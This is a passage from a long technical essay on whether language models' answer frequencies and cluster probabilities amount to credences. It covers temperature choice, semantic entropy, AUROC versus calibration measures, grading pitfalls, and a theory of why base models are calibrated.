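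One reply is that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary. Training adjusts the network's parameters to correct its predictions at that temperature, so the resulting probabilities are the model's own estimates of what comes next. Similarly, top-p sampling with p = 1 excludes no tokens and draws each one with the probability the network gives it. On this view, other temperatures and lower values of p distort the model's estimates.

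This reply is a good one for a base model. The number 1 has no significance in itself, since an engineer could double every score in the network's last layer and recover the original probabilities by sampling at temperature 2. The distribution that training evaluated with log loss is special, and the reply identifies that distribution however the scores are scaled. This answers only the objection that the choice of temperature is arbitrary, not the objection about the missing mechanism. Experiments are needed to determine whether the frequencies at temperature 1 are calibrated.

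### What post-training does to the reply

The case for reading the probabilities at temperature 1 is weaker for models that have gone through post-training, which are the ones most people use. Supervised instruction tuning still uses log loss, but on a much smaller set of chosen responses. Reinforcement learning rewards answers instead of grading the probabilities as predictions. Developers may still have sampled at temperature 1 during reinforcement learning, but that training did not adjust the probabilities to match any frequencies.

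Karan and Du review evidence that reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly sharpens what the base model already does. The trained models' solutions are mostly ones to which the base model gives high probability, and when each model gets many attempts at a problem, base models solve more problems than the trained ones. Researchers still dispute how far this goes. If post-training did exactly the same thing as squaring the token probabilities, then in the example with "Yes", "Sure" and "Absolutely", the base model would give B 0.60 and A 0.40, while the post-trained model would give A 0.57 and B 0.43, both at temperature 1.

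Post-training changes the model's weights, so a defender can say that the post-trained model has a new credence. That answers the objection that decoding settings are outside the model. But it is hard to see why the model's credence about Fincher should be different when post-training only sharpened the probabilities uniformly, which a user could have done with a temperature of 0.5.

Raising the temperature to 2 would undo the squaring and restore the base model's probabilities, but in general no temperature can restore them. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 as a low-compute alternative to fine-tuning models for better-calibrated output probabilities. Temperature did not match fine-tuning, even with the best value chosen for each prompt afterwards. Temperature can flatten or sharpen a model's distribution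 over tokens but can't change their order, so if post-training has reordered the tokens, no temperature will recover the earlier distribution.

Researchers who want calibrated probabilities from post-trained models don't assume that the temperature should be 1. *DiCal* (2026) fits a temperature to the post-trained model and leaves the pretrained reference model at 1. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B was best calibrated at a temperature of 3.3 on 40,000 two-option questions about latitude. At that setting, a probability that was 0.95 at temperature 1 becomes 0.71. Calibration therefore gives no reason to prefer temperature 1 for that model, and the reason from pretraining no longer applies directly. The 0.95 could still be the model's credence, because credences can be overconfident.

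### The temperature that detected errors best in 2023

In early work on semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues chose the temperature to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than to measure a credence. They tried several temperatures on OPT models without fine-tuning and found that 0.5 worked best, on both trivia questions and questions about a supplied passage. They explained this as a compromise between higher temperatures, which produce more varied answers that cover more of the possible meanings, and lower temperatures, which produce more accurate answers. On the passage questions, high temperatures harmed semantic entropy so much that entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning did better.

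Beam sampling, which concentrates on high-probability strings, roughly halved the diversity of the answers, from 0.490 to 0.258 on the paper's scale, and AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.735.

Later researchers used other settings. Lin and colleagues kept the software's defaults, which were a temperature of 1 for most models but 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9 for LLaMA 2. They found that lowering the temperature to 0.5 made uncertainty harder to estimate. McCabe and colleagues followed Farquhar and colleagues in sampling at 1 to measure uncertainty and at 0.1 to get the answer they graded. *HACK* (2025) computed semantic entropy for Mistral models at 1 and 0.5, and more of the wrong answers looked certain at 0.5.

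The 2023 result therefore covers only some older models and one task. They were base models, for which there is the best reason to privilege temperature 1, but a different temperature did better. Someone who reads these probabilities as credences can accept this, since a distorted number may still rank answers well.

### Fitting one temperature to the answers

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of how temperature affects the probabilities of meanings. Earlier work had mostly checked how well semantic uncertainty scores ranked answers. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues also measured calibration, and they fitted the temperature to data instead of choosing it by convention.

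Lamb and colleagues used three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and three sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), Google searches (Natural Questions) and questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD). For each model and question set, they fitted a single temperature on about 60,000 questions to improve the model's score on the tokens of the reference answers. The score was either log loss or a variant that also flattens the distribution wherever the model's top token is wrong. They chose between the two by squared error on 2,000 further questions and tested the result on another 2,000, with ten sampled answers each.

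They computed confidence in seven ways, each rescaled so that the clusters sum to 1:

- the share of sampled answers in the cluster;
- the sum of the answers' length-normalised probabilities;
- the mean of those probabilities;
- the share multiplied by the product of the length-normalised probabilities;
- a sharpened or flattened version of that product;
- the sum reduced by a penalty that depends on how the probabilities are spread within the cluster;
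- the share multiplied by the product raised to an adjustable power.

Only the first directly estimates how often the model expresses each meaning, so the table uses it. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across equal-sized groups of questions, sorted by confidence. The two middle columns give the error at fixed temperatures, using Lamb and colleagues' labels.

| Questions | Model | Error, labelled 1.0 | Error, labelled 0.5 | Fitted temperature | Error when fitted |
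|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Llama | 0.184 | 0.070 | 1.26 | 0.049 |
| Trivia | Qwen | 0.308 | 0.165 | 1.80 | 0.080 |
| Trivia | Mistral | 0.175 | 0.062 | 1.18 | 0.064 |
| Searches | Llama | 0.356 | 0.158 | 2.00 | 0.057 |
| Searches | Qwen | 0.487 | 0.319 | 2.41 | 0.155 |
| Searches | Mistral | 0.300 | 0.087 | 1.70 | 0.055 |
| Passages | Llama | 0.047 | 0.042 | 1.38 | 0.049 |
| Passages | Qwen | 0.051 | 0.050 | 1.75 | 0.058 |
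| Passages | Mistral | 0.060 | 0.081 | 1.09 | 0.104 |

The labels of the two fixed temperatures, 0.5 and 1, are probably swapped. As labelled, the results for trivia and searches show moderate overconfidence at 0.5, much more at 1, and the least at a fitted temperature above 1. But raising the temperature spreads the answers out, so overconfidence should fall steadily from 0.5 to 1 to the fitted value. For Mistral on trivia, the fitted temperature was exactly 1.00 for five of the seven measures, and four of those five calibration errors nearly match the results labelled 0.5. If the labels are swapped, calibration on trivia and searches was much better at temperature 1 than at 0.5.

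The benefit of fitting doesn't depend on the labels. On searches, where the models were most overconfident, fitting cut the error to between about a third and two thirds of what it was under the better fixed setting. On passages, where the models answered about 95% of questions correctly and were already well calibrated, fitting made calibration slightly worse.

Fitting usually improved discrimination too. For the sum of length-normalised probabilities, AUROC was higher than at the setting labelled 0.5 in all nine combinations. It rose from 0.741 to 0.810 for Llama on searches, for example, and from 0.849 to 0.865 for Mistral on trivia. Results for simple counting were mixed, with AUROC rising from 0.618 to 0.726 for Qwen on passages but falling from 0.748 to 0.728 for Mistral on searches.

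The seven measures also agreed less with one another at the fitted temperature. For Llama on searches, their correlations were above 0.9 at both fixed temperatures but as low as 0.65 at the fitted one. When a low temperature puts nearly every answer in one cluster, almost any formula gives that cluster a number close to 1. The choice of formula matters more when the answers are spread across more clusters.

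### Why one number did better than many

Lamb and colleagues compared the single temperature with two more flexible corrections. A form of Platt scaling gives each token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset. Adaptive temperature scaling trains a small additional network to set a separate temperature at every position in the answer. For Qwen on trivia, the calibration error was 0.080 with the single temperature, 0.170 with Platt scaling and 0.204 with adaptive temperature scaling.

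Their explanation is that the flexible methods fit the wrong tokens. Most of the tokens in an answer are filler, such as punctuation and words like "the", so a method with millions of parameters can lower its training loss by predicting filler better, without improving on the words that carry the meaning. The adaptive method often reached a training loss near zero and still did badly on meanings, while the single temperature had a higher training loss and did better. A single temperature applies to every token in the answer, so it can't be fitted to the filler alone. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately, for example by fitting the adaptive method only to the tokens that matter.

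They also argue that a single temperature never changes the order of the tokens at a given position, while Platt scaling can push an important word below a common one. They are right about tokens, but temperature can change the order of meanings. In the *Fight Club* example, the more probable meaning changes with temperature even though the four replies stay in the same order.

### When the best temperature differs

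Llama's fitted temperature for counting was 1.26 on trivia and 2.00 on searches. Many questions could belong to either set. Suppose the model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The first answer's probability becomes 0.85 if the researcher classes the question as trivia and 0.75 if the researcher classes it as a search. The fitted number depends on the researcher's choice of questions, as it did with the maps fitted to famous and obscure films, so it isn't the model's own credence. Lamb and colleagues write that fitting a temperature to a task "adjusts the model's beliefs", but it doesn't change the model's weights.

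The number at temperature 1 could still be a credence even if fitted temperatures differ. A person can be slightly overconfident about history and very overconfident about finance, and a statistician would need to correct their forecasts by a different amount for each subject. Similarly, if a model had fixed credences that were overconfident to different degrees, we would expect different fitted temperatures.

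The best temperature also depends on how the answers will be used. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that the best temperature for taking a majority vote among samples differs from the best one for picking the best sample. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) studied how often at least one of K attempts at a question succeeds. Harder questions were less likely to share a good temperature, but varying the temperature across attempts usually added little compared with using a single temperature tuned to K. A single temperature can therefore be adequate for one use without being right for all of them, and none of these uses is measuring what the model believes.

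*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that a model may have no single temperature at which it is calibrated on every dataset, but that training could produce an equally capable model that does. It proposes fitting the temperature and the weights together. If this produced a model that was calibrated at a temperature of 1.5, for example, then 1.5 would be that model's privileged setting by Keeling and Street's criterion, because training would have corrected its probabilities at that temperature.

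## What success at detecting wrong answers shows

Researchers have mostly judged semantic entropy by how well it separates a model's wrong answers from its right ones. It often does this well enough to be useful, and a defender of the credence reading might take that success as evidence that the underlying cluster probabilities are degrees of belief. Whether the success is such evidence depends on what AUROC, the usual measure of it, takes into account.

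### How AUROC works

AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score u than a random right one, counts ties as half:

AUROC = P(u_wrong > u_right) + ½ P(u_wrong = u_right)

A perfect score gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. For a confidence score the direction is reversed, so the right answer should have the higher number.

Suppose a model answers four questions, with confidences of 0.99 and 0.98 in the two right answers and 0.97 and 0.96 in the two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in all four pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But half the answers are wrong, and anyone who read these confidences as probabilities of being right would expect nearly all of the answers to be right.

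A second model gives the same four answers with a confidence of 0.5 in each. It is perfectly calibrated, but every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, ranks the two models in the opposite order. The first scores 0.47 and the second 0.25, where lower is better.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every confidence leaves it unchanged. This is why researchers can use it for semantic entropy, which isn't a probability and can exceed 1.

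Even ideal credences don't usually have an AUROC of 1. If a model has a confidence of 0.6 in half its answers and 0.9 in the other half, and is right 60% and 90% of the time respectively, its AUROC is 0.70. If the confidences are 0.1 and 0.9 and calibration is still perfect, the AUROC is 0.90. AUROC therefore depends partly on how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model.

### The scores of 2023 and 2024

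Kuhn and colleagues got their main results from the largest of their OPT models. It correctly answered 51% of about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and 82% of about 8,000 from CoQA, where the questions are about supplied passages. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

Counting distinct meanings scored 0.79 on TriviaQA, close to semantic entropy, but only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the samples had 3.89 meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Most of the success on TriviaQA therefore came from detecting that the answers differed, without using their probabilities. Grouping by meaning also added little, since a length-normalised entropy over strings scored 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on CoQA.

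Grouping helped more when the answers were full sentences, which can be worded in more ways. Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of 400 questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, Google searches, life sciences and arithmetic. They withheld the supporting passages so that the models would make more mistakes. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over strings. Asking the model whether its answer was true, after showing it solved examples, scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687.

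The gap between 0.790 and 0.691 is the result most relevant to the credence reading. Uncertainty measured over meanings tracks error better than uncertainty measured over wordings, as one would expect if the model's uncertainty concerned propositions. However, the averages hide some variation between question sets. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* reports that, for Falcon 7B on the same five sets, ordinary semantic entropy ranged from 0.665 on general knowledge to 0.831 on life sciences.

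### Newer benchmarks

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 methods on 539 questions that human annotators had checked to make sure each had exactly one right answer. The table gives the AUROC of three of the methods. For the last column, the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked it for the probability that the answer was correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Number of meanings | Stated probability |
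|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 0.807 | 0.780 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 0.804 | 0.743 | 0.723 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% | 0.767 | 0.725 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 0.847 | 0.822 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.921 |

Semantic entropy performed about as well on the four open models as it did in 2024. For GPT-4.1, asking the model directly worked much better. The gap of 0.19 between the two methods is probably too large to be chance, even though GPT-4.1 got only 28 questions wrong, which makes the standard error of its semantic entropy score about 0.05.

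The GPT-4.1 result is a problem for the view that the model's credence is its cluster probability. When GPT-4.1 was wrong, it often stated a lower probability even though its sampled answers showed less sign of doubt. A model would behave this way if it always gave its best guess and expressed doubt only when asked, much like the unsure model in Wagner and Abend's date-of-birth example.

The advantage of asking a model for its probability does not grow steadily as models improve. *Why Don't You Know?* tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 only with methods that need just text, because token probabilities aren't available for those models. It scored how well each method chose which answers to reject, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For GPT-5.4, the best method based on agreement among sampled answers scored 0.745, and stated probability scored 0.625. For GPT-5.6, the scores were 0.623 for agreement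 and 0.478 for stated probability.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, among others. On trivia, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.81 for the four small models, and counting the distinct meanings did slightly better for each. On school mathematics and programming tasks, which the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.54 for three of the models, close to chance. An uncertainty score that works for factual questions may therefore fail on problems that take several steps.

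Ou and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 3B also show that a score can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. On trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 and a calibration error of 0.31, while the average entropy of the individual tokens had an AUROC of only 0.59 and a calibration error of 0.06. That low calibration error does not make token entropy the better set of credences, because its Brier score was 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored. An entropy's calibration error also depends on the rule for converting it into a confidence, so the 0.31 may reflect the rule as much as the model.

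### How researchers mark the answers

To calculate AUROC, each answer must first be marked right or wrong, and a program usually does this when there are thousands of free-text answers. Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer, and marked an answer right if it scored above 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because only one of its six words matches, so the program would mark it wrong.

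The marking error was small for the short answers in that study. A hand check of 200 answers from each set agreed with the program in 96% of cases on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. Changing the marking rule hardly affected the AUROC on TriviaQA, but on CoQA, requiring an exact match lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67.

Random marking errors do limited harm. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if each mark is wrong with probability p, the measured value is

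AUROC_measured = AUROC_true × (1 − 2p) + p

Random marking errors pull every method's score towards 0.5 and don't favour any method. If 4% of marks are wrong, and right and wrong answers are about equally common, as they were on TriviaQA, a measured 0.83 would correspond to a true value of about 0.86.

Marking errors are worse when they depend on the answer. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied the effect of length. A long answer usually has a low string probability, so many methods rate it as uncertain. A marking program based on word overlap is also more likely to mark it wrong. The method then appears to have detected a mistake, when the answer's length alone produced both results.

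In a comparison of eight uncertainty methods under seven marking rules, the order of the methods changed with the rule. When answers were marked by word overlap, answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score. When a language model did the marking, length came last. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and their marks agreed best with those of the language-model judges. This favours the 2024 results of Farquhar and colleagues over those of 2023, since they had GPT-4 mark the sentence-length answers and checked its marks against human ones.

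A model used as a judge may mark the same answer differently when asked again. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's average score could reach 0.04, and that using four judges roughly halved it. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless researchers average over several judges. The gap of 0.10 between semantic entropy and entropy over strings is much harder to explain this way.

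A researcher could make a method look better by choosing the marking rule that favours it most. Semantic entropy without length normalisation ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time when several judges did the marking, and 33% of the time under the rule that suited it best. With length normalisation, the figures were 56% and 67%, so its high ranking depended less on the choice of rule.

### The obstacle to using the Brier score

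Kuhn and colleagues preferred AUROC to the Brier score because they thought it was intractable to estimate the total probability of a meaning in free text. They considered entropy easier to estimate because it is an average, which sampling can approximate.

The share of sampled answers that fall in a cluster estimates the cluster's probability. Farquhar and colleagues noted that these shares converge on the right distribution as the number of samples grows. They didn't use the shares to compute a Brier score, but it would be possible to do so.

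What remains is sampling error, which has a known size. For a fixed cluster with true probability p, using n samples raises the expected Brier score by

p(1 − p)/n

With p = 0.7 and ten samples, the increase is 0.021, and a researcher can reduce it by sampling more or subtract an estimate of it. Researchers such as Lamb and Nakkiran have since measured the calibration of meanings directly. AUROC is still a reasonable choice for deciding which answers to check, but it is no longer the only option for free text.

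### Confabulations and consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect one kind of mistake, which they call a confabulation. A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D, although the instructions are the same each time.

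A consistent error is one that the model makes nearly every time. The model may have learned a common misconception from its training text, or it may repeat the same mistake in reasoning. Its sampled answers then agree, so the semantic entropy is low and the detector doesn't flag the answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address such cases.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" argues that confabulations were a main category of error, because a classifier trained on internal activations did worse than semantic entropy even though it could in principle have caught other kinds of mistakes too. This is weak evidence, since a simple classifier trained on a few hundred questions may do badly for many reasons.

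The AUROC itself gives a firmer limit. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the model gives at least as consistently as its typical right answers. Semantic entropy can do no better than chance on these. Even if it ranked all the other wrong answers perfectly,

AUROC ≤ (1 − f) × 1 + f × 0.5 = 1 − f/2

The average of 0.790 therefore implies that f was at most 42%, and the judge may have marked some of those answers wrong when they were right. For GPT-4.1, with an AUROC of 0.731, the limit is 54%. These are upper limits rather than estimates, but consistent errors could still make up a large share of a strong model's wrong answers.

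Consistent errors count against semantic entropy as a detector, but not against the view that the cluster probability is a credence. Many doctors in 1970 were sure that stress caused most stomach ulcers, and would have bet heavily on it. They were wrong, because a bacterium causes many ulcers, but they still had a high degree of belief. If a model answers "stress" 98 times in 100, a defender of the view can likewise say that it has a credence of 0.98 in a falsehood.

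These errors do not support the credence reading either, because a model that only imitated its training text would repeat a common misconception just as consistently.

### What a good ranking supports

An AUROC of around 0.8 shows that cluster probabilities are related to whether answers are true. If the AUROC had been close to 0.5 on factual questions, the probabilities could have been credences only if the models' confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and nobody could have used the probabilities to make a helpful estimate either.

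The result is also compatible with the sceptic's account, however. Writers agree about well-known facts, and what they agree on is usually true, so a model that imitates them will answer questions about those facts consistently and correctly. Where the training text contains little about a question, the model has no settled answer to reproduce, so its sampled answers vary and are often wrong. The spread of the answers would then predict errors without being a degree of belief. Answer length is a cruder example of such a predictor. Nobody considers it a credence, but it ranked in the top three 31% of the time in the comparison by Ielanskyi and colleagues, even when several judges marked the answers.

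The result fits most easily with the view that cluster probabilities are raw data. On that view, confidence only has to rise and fall with the cluster probability, and a good ranking is evidence of that kind of relation between the probability and being right. But this is weak support, because AUROC is the same for a probability and any increasing function of it. If semantic confidence is 0.9 on one question and 0.6 on another, the model's credences might be 0.9 and 0.6, or their squares, 0.81 and 0.36, or 0.7 and 0.55. All three pairs put the questions in the same order. The claim that the credence is 0.9 is about the value, so only a test that uses the values can support or undermine it.

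## Calibration in models trained only to predict text

Unlike AUROC, calibration depends on the values of the cluster probabilities. Base models are the natural place to look for it, because they are trained with log loss, which rewards probabilities that match frequencies, and have had no later training that rewards always giving the best guess.

Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2025 that the semantic confidence of base models is calibrated on several kinds of question, and they proposed a theory of why. The theory matters because sceptics complain that nobody has explained how answer frequencies could come to reflect a model's confidence.

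### Turning a text generator into a classifier

The definitions start from a collapsing function, B, which takes a question x and a written answer s and returns one of K classes. Applying B to everything the model might write turns the text generator into a classifier. If B groups answers by meaning, the classifier's probabilities are the cluster probabilities, and the largest of them is the semantic confidence. The model is confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every value q that its semantic confidence takes,

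P(leading answer is right | semantic confidence = q) = q

An answer counts as right if it falls in the same class as the reference answer. B can group answers by meaning, length or first word, and a model might be calibrated for one grouping but not another.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. The datasets were GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), and TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions). Each prompt began with five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers varied the grammar of the example sentences so that the models would word the same answer in different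 ways.

For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, the setting that Keeling and Street consider least arbitrary. They used simple text matching to extract the final answer from most of the mathematics replies, and a second language model to judge which answers to the factual questions agreed. In total they ran more than 650 evaluations, some of them on post-trained versions of the models.

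Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed calibration error, which takes a weighted average over neighbouring confidences instead of using the usual bands of confidence, so the result doesn't depend on where the bands begin. An error of 0.02 means that confidence and accuracy differ by roughly two percentage points.

### How well calibrated the base models were

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. On the competition problems, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. This was not true of base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics, or of many post-trained models.

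SimpleQA makes the result more impressive because it selected questions that were hard for earlier OpenAI models. Choosing questions that models get wrong should favour those they answer wrongly with high confidence, yet the base models remained calibrated there too.

Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Developers often don't publish how much data and computing power they train with, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. A small model can be calibrated because its answers vary more. If it gets 10% of a set of questions right, its most probable answers only have to average a probability of about 0.1 for it to be calibrated. There was at least one exception, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, which had a high calibration error when it answered the grade-school problems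 in full sentences.

Errors as small as 0.02 are close to the limit of what the method can measure, because semantic confidence is still biased upward even with 50 samples. If two answers are equally probable, the larger cluster's share averages 0.56 instead of 0.5. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid this bias by choosing the leading answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. On five commercial models and three sets of questions, splitting the samples lowered the calibration error by 0.006 to 0.020. The remaining errors were between 0.17 and 0.67, which shows that models can easily fail this kind of test.

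A confidence score can also have a low calibration error and still be useless. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, point out that this happens when nearly all of a model's confidences are close to its average accuracy. For each evaluation, Nakkiran and colleagues plot accuracy against confidence and show how often each level of confidence occurs, which would reveal such a case.

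Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, later tested six base models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each answer was a single letter, so the researchers did not need to group answers by meaning. They also showed the models one option at a time and asked for the percentage chance that it was correct. The table gives the calibration error for both methods.

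| Base model | Accuracy | Error of letter probabilities | Error of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The letter probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and the larger model in a family was not reliably better. The stated percentages were much worse. Looking for credences in these models' reports about themselves would therefore lead to a different verdict than looking at their answers. The comparison is a little unfair, since base models have not been trained to follow instructions and may produce a percentage that has little to do with the question.

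This study and the two before it don't repeat the main experiment, which used free answers from base models. Müller and colleagues tested long scientific answers but left out base models because they couldn't follow the tasks well enough. The base-model result therefore covers only short answers, to both easy and difficult questions.

### Why miscalibration would cost the model something

A model that reached the lowest possible loss everywhere would match the frequencies in its training text. No real model reaches that minimum, so an explanation of calibration has to cover imperfect ones. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) used a weaker condition, local loss optimality, which a predictor meets if no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss by much. They proved that such a predictor is nearly calibrated, and that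 a nearly calibrated predictor nearly meets the condition.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended this to meanings. Suppose that on all questions where a model's semantic confidence is c, the leading answer is right with frequency a. One possible adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the leading cluster by the same factor, eᵗ, and rescales all the strings so that they sum to 1. The average loss on these questions then changes by

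Δ(t) = log(1 − c + c × eᵗ) − a × t

The logarithm comes from the rescaling, and the last term comes from the questions where the reference answer is in the leading cluster. At t = 0, the slope is c − a. A small negative t therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident (c > a), and a small positive t lowers it if the model is underconfident (c < a). If c equals a, no adjustment of any size lowers the loss, because the curve bends upward everywhere.

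A model is therefore calibrated on its leading answer exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. The proof of this step is complete and holds for any collapsing function.

The equivalence also indicates how much pressure training puts on a model to be calibrated. If the model's confidence is 0.7 and its accuracy is 0.6, the best adjustment lowers the loss by 0.023 per answer. If its accuracy is 0.68, the best adjustment lowers the loss by only 0.001. Training therefore puts clear pressure on the model to correct large errors but very little to correct the last few percentage points, so one would expect calibration to be good but not perfect.

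### Why training should remove the cost

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining leaves no reduction in loss that the model could easily have learned. Under this assumption, if lowering the probability of the model's leading answers would reduce the loss, and the change is simple for the network, training will already have made it. A related theorem supports this assumption. It shows that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments can't improve slightly larger networks that have been trained to the lowest loss they can reach. The theorem doesn't cover the way developers train language models, and Błasiok and colleagues say only that well-trained networks plausibly meet this assumption.

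The assumption helps explain why image classifiers are often overconfident even though developers train them with the same loss. Developers of language models watch the loss on text held out from training and stop before it rises. Developers of classifiers care more about the number of correct labels, so they often keep training while the loss on new images rises. A classifier trained this way can still have room for easy improvements in its loss.

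### Why the model has to anticipate its own answer

A network can't directly change the probability of a whole cluster of answers with the same meaning, because it only outputs probabilities for the next token. To make answers that mean "Canberra" less likely, it has to start adjusting probabilities at the first token, before the answer has appeared.

Let g be the chance that an answer will end up in the leading cluster, given the tokens written so far. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that multiplying each next token's probability by

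1 + (eᵗ − 1) × g

and rescaling produces exactly the required change in the cluster. Here g is the value after adding that token.

For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might give Canberra a cluster probability of 0.70 and Sydney 0.30. If it is right 60% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 0.70, the best correction has eᵗ = 0.643. The table shows how this correction affects the first token if each city name is a single token.

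| First token | Original probability | g: chance of ending in Canberra | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| "It" | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| "Sydney" | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

After "It", the same rule lowers the chance of Canberra from 0.9 to 0.85. The total probability of Canberra is then 0.21 + 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.6.

The calculation uses only the semantic confidence at the start and the value of g at each token, so it doesn't require the right answer. A network that could work out these two quantities would need only a small additional circuit to make the correction. The theorem shows that such a circuit exists but not that training would produce it, so whether the correction is easy to learn, as conjectured, is still unproven.

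The steps imply that a base model will be calibrated on its leading answers if it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be spread over meanings. A model should usually meet this condition when it answers factual questions directly. When it has to work through multi-step arithmetic, it may not be able to predict its answer beforehand.

### The adapter test

This prediction can be tested without an answer key, because it concerns only the model's answers to a set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues applied low-rank adaptation to five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This method trains a small number of additional weights, called an adapter, and leaves the network's existing weights unchanged.

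For each grade-school mathematics problem, the researchers sampled 50 responses from the original model and kept only the final answer from each. They then trained the adapter to give those final answers immediately after the question. If the original model had reasoned step by step, the adapted model had to match its spread of answers, including the wrong ones, without that reasoning. The researchers held out 2,000 problems to test how well it did this.

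The measure was

gap = log loss of the adapted model − semantic entropy of the original model

The gap is zero if the adapted model gives each answer the same probability as the original model does. Suppose the original model answers 72 in 70% of samples and 60 in the rest. Its semantic entropy is 0.611. An adapted model that gave each answer a probability of 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.693, so the gap would be 0.082.

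Five models, each tested with three styles of answer, gave 15 results. The original model was well calibrated where the gap was small. The gap and the calibration error were both large when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

The result agrees with the theory, but 15 points from one model family and one set of problems are not much evidence. Much of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and answering directly, and reasoning might harm calibration for some other reason. The smallest model is more informative, since it did badly on both measures without reasoning. A stronger test would check whether differences in the gap predict differences in calibration among direct answers to many kinds of question.

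### Whether this is the missing mechanism

Keeling and Street allowed that someone might find a reason to treat answer frequencies as evidence of credences. The new theory supplies part of that reason. It explains why answers that a model gives in 70% of its samples, such as "Canberra", should be right about 70% of the time, and correctly predicts some of the conditions under which this fails.

However, the theory connects answer frequencies to accuracy, whereas Keeling and Street asked for a connection between answer frequencies and credences. A thermometer measures temperature because temperature causes its mercury to expand. In this theory, the training text causes the answer frequencies and no step requires a degree of belief, so the theory would be equally true of a network that had no beliefs.

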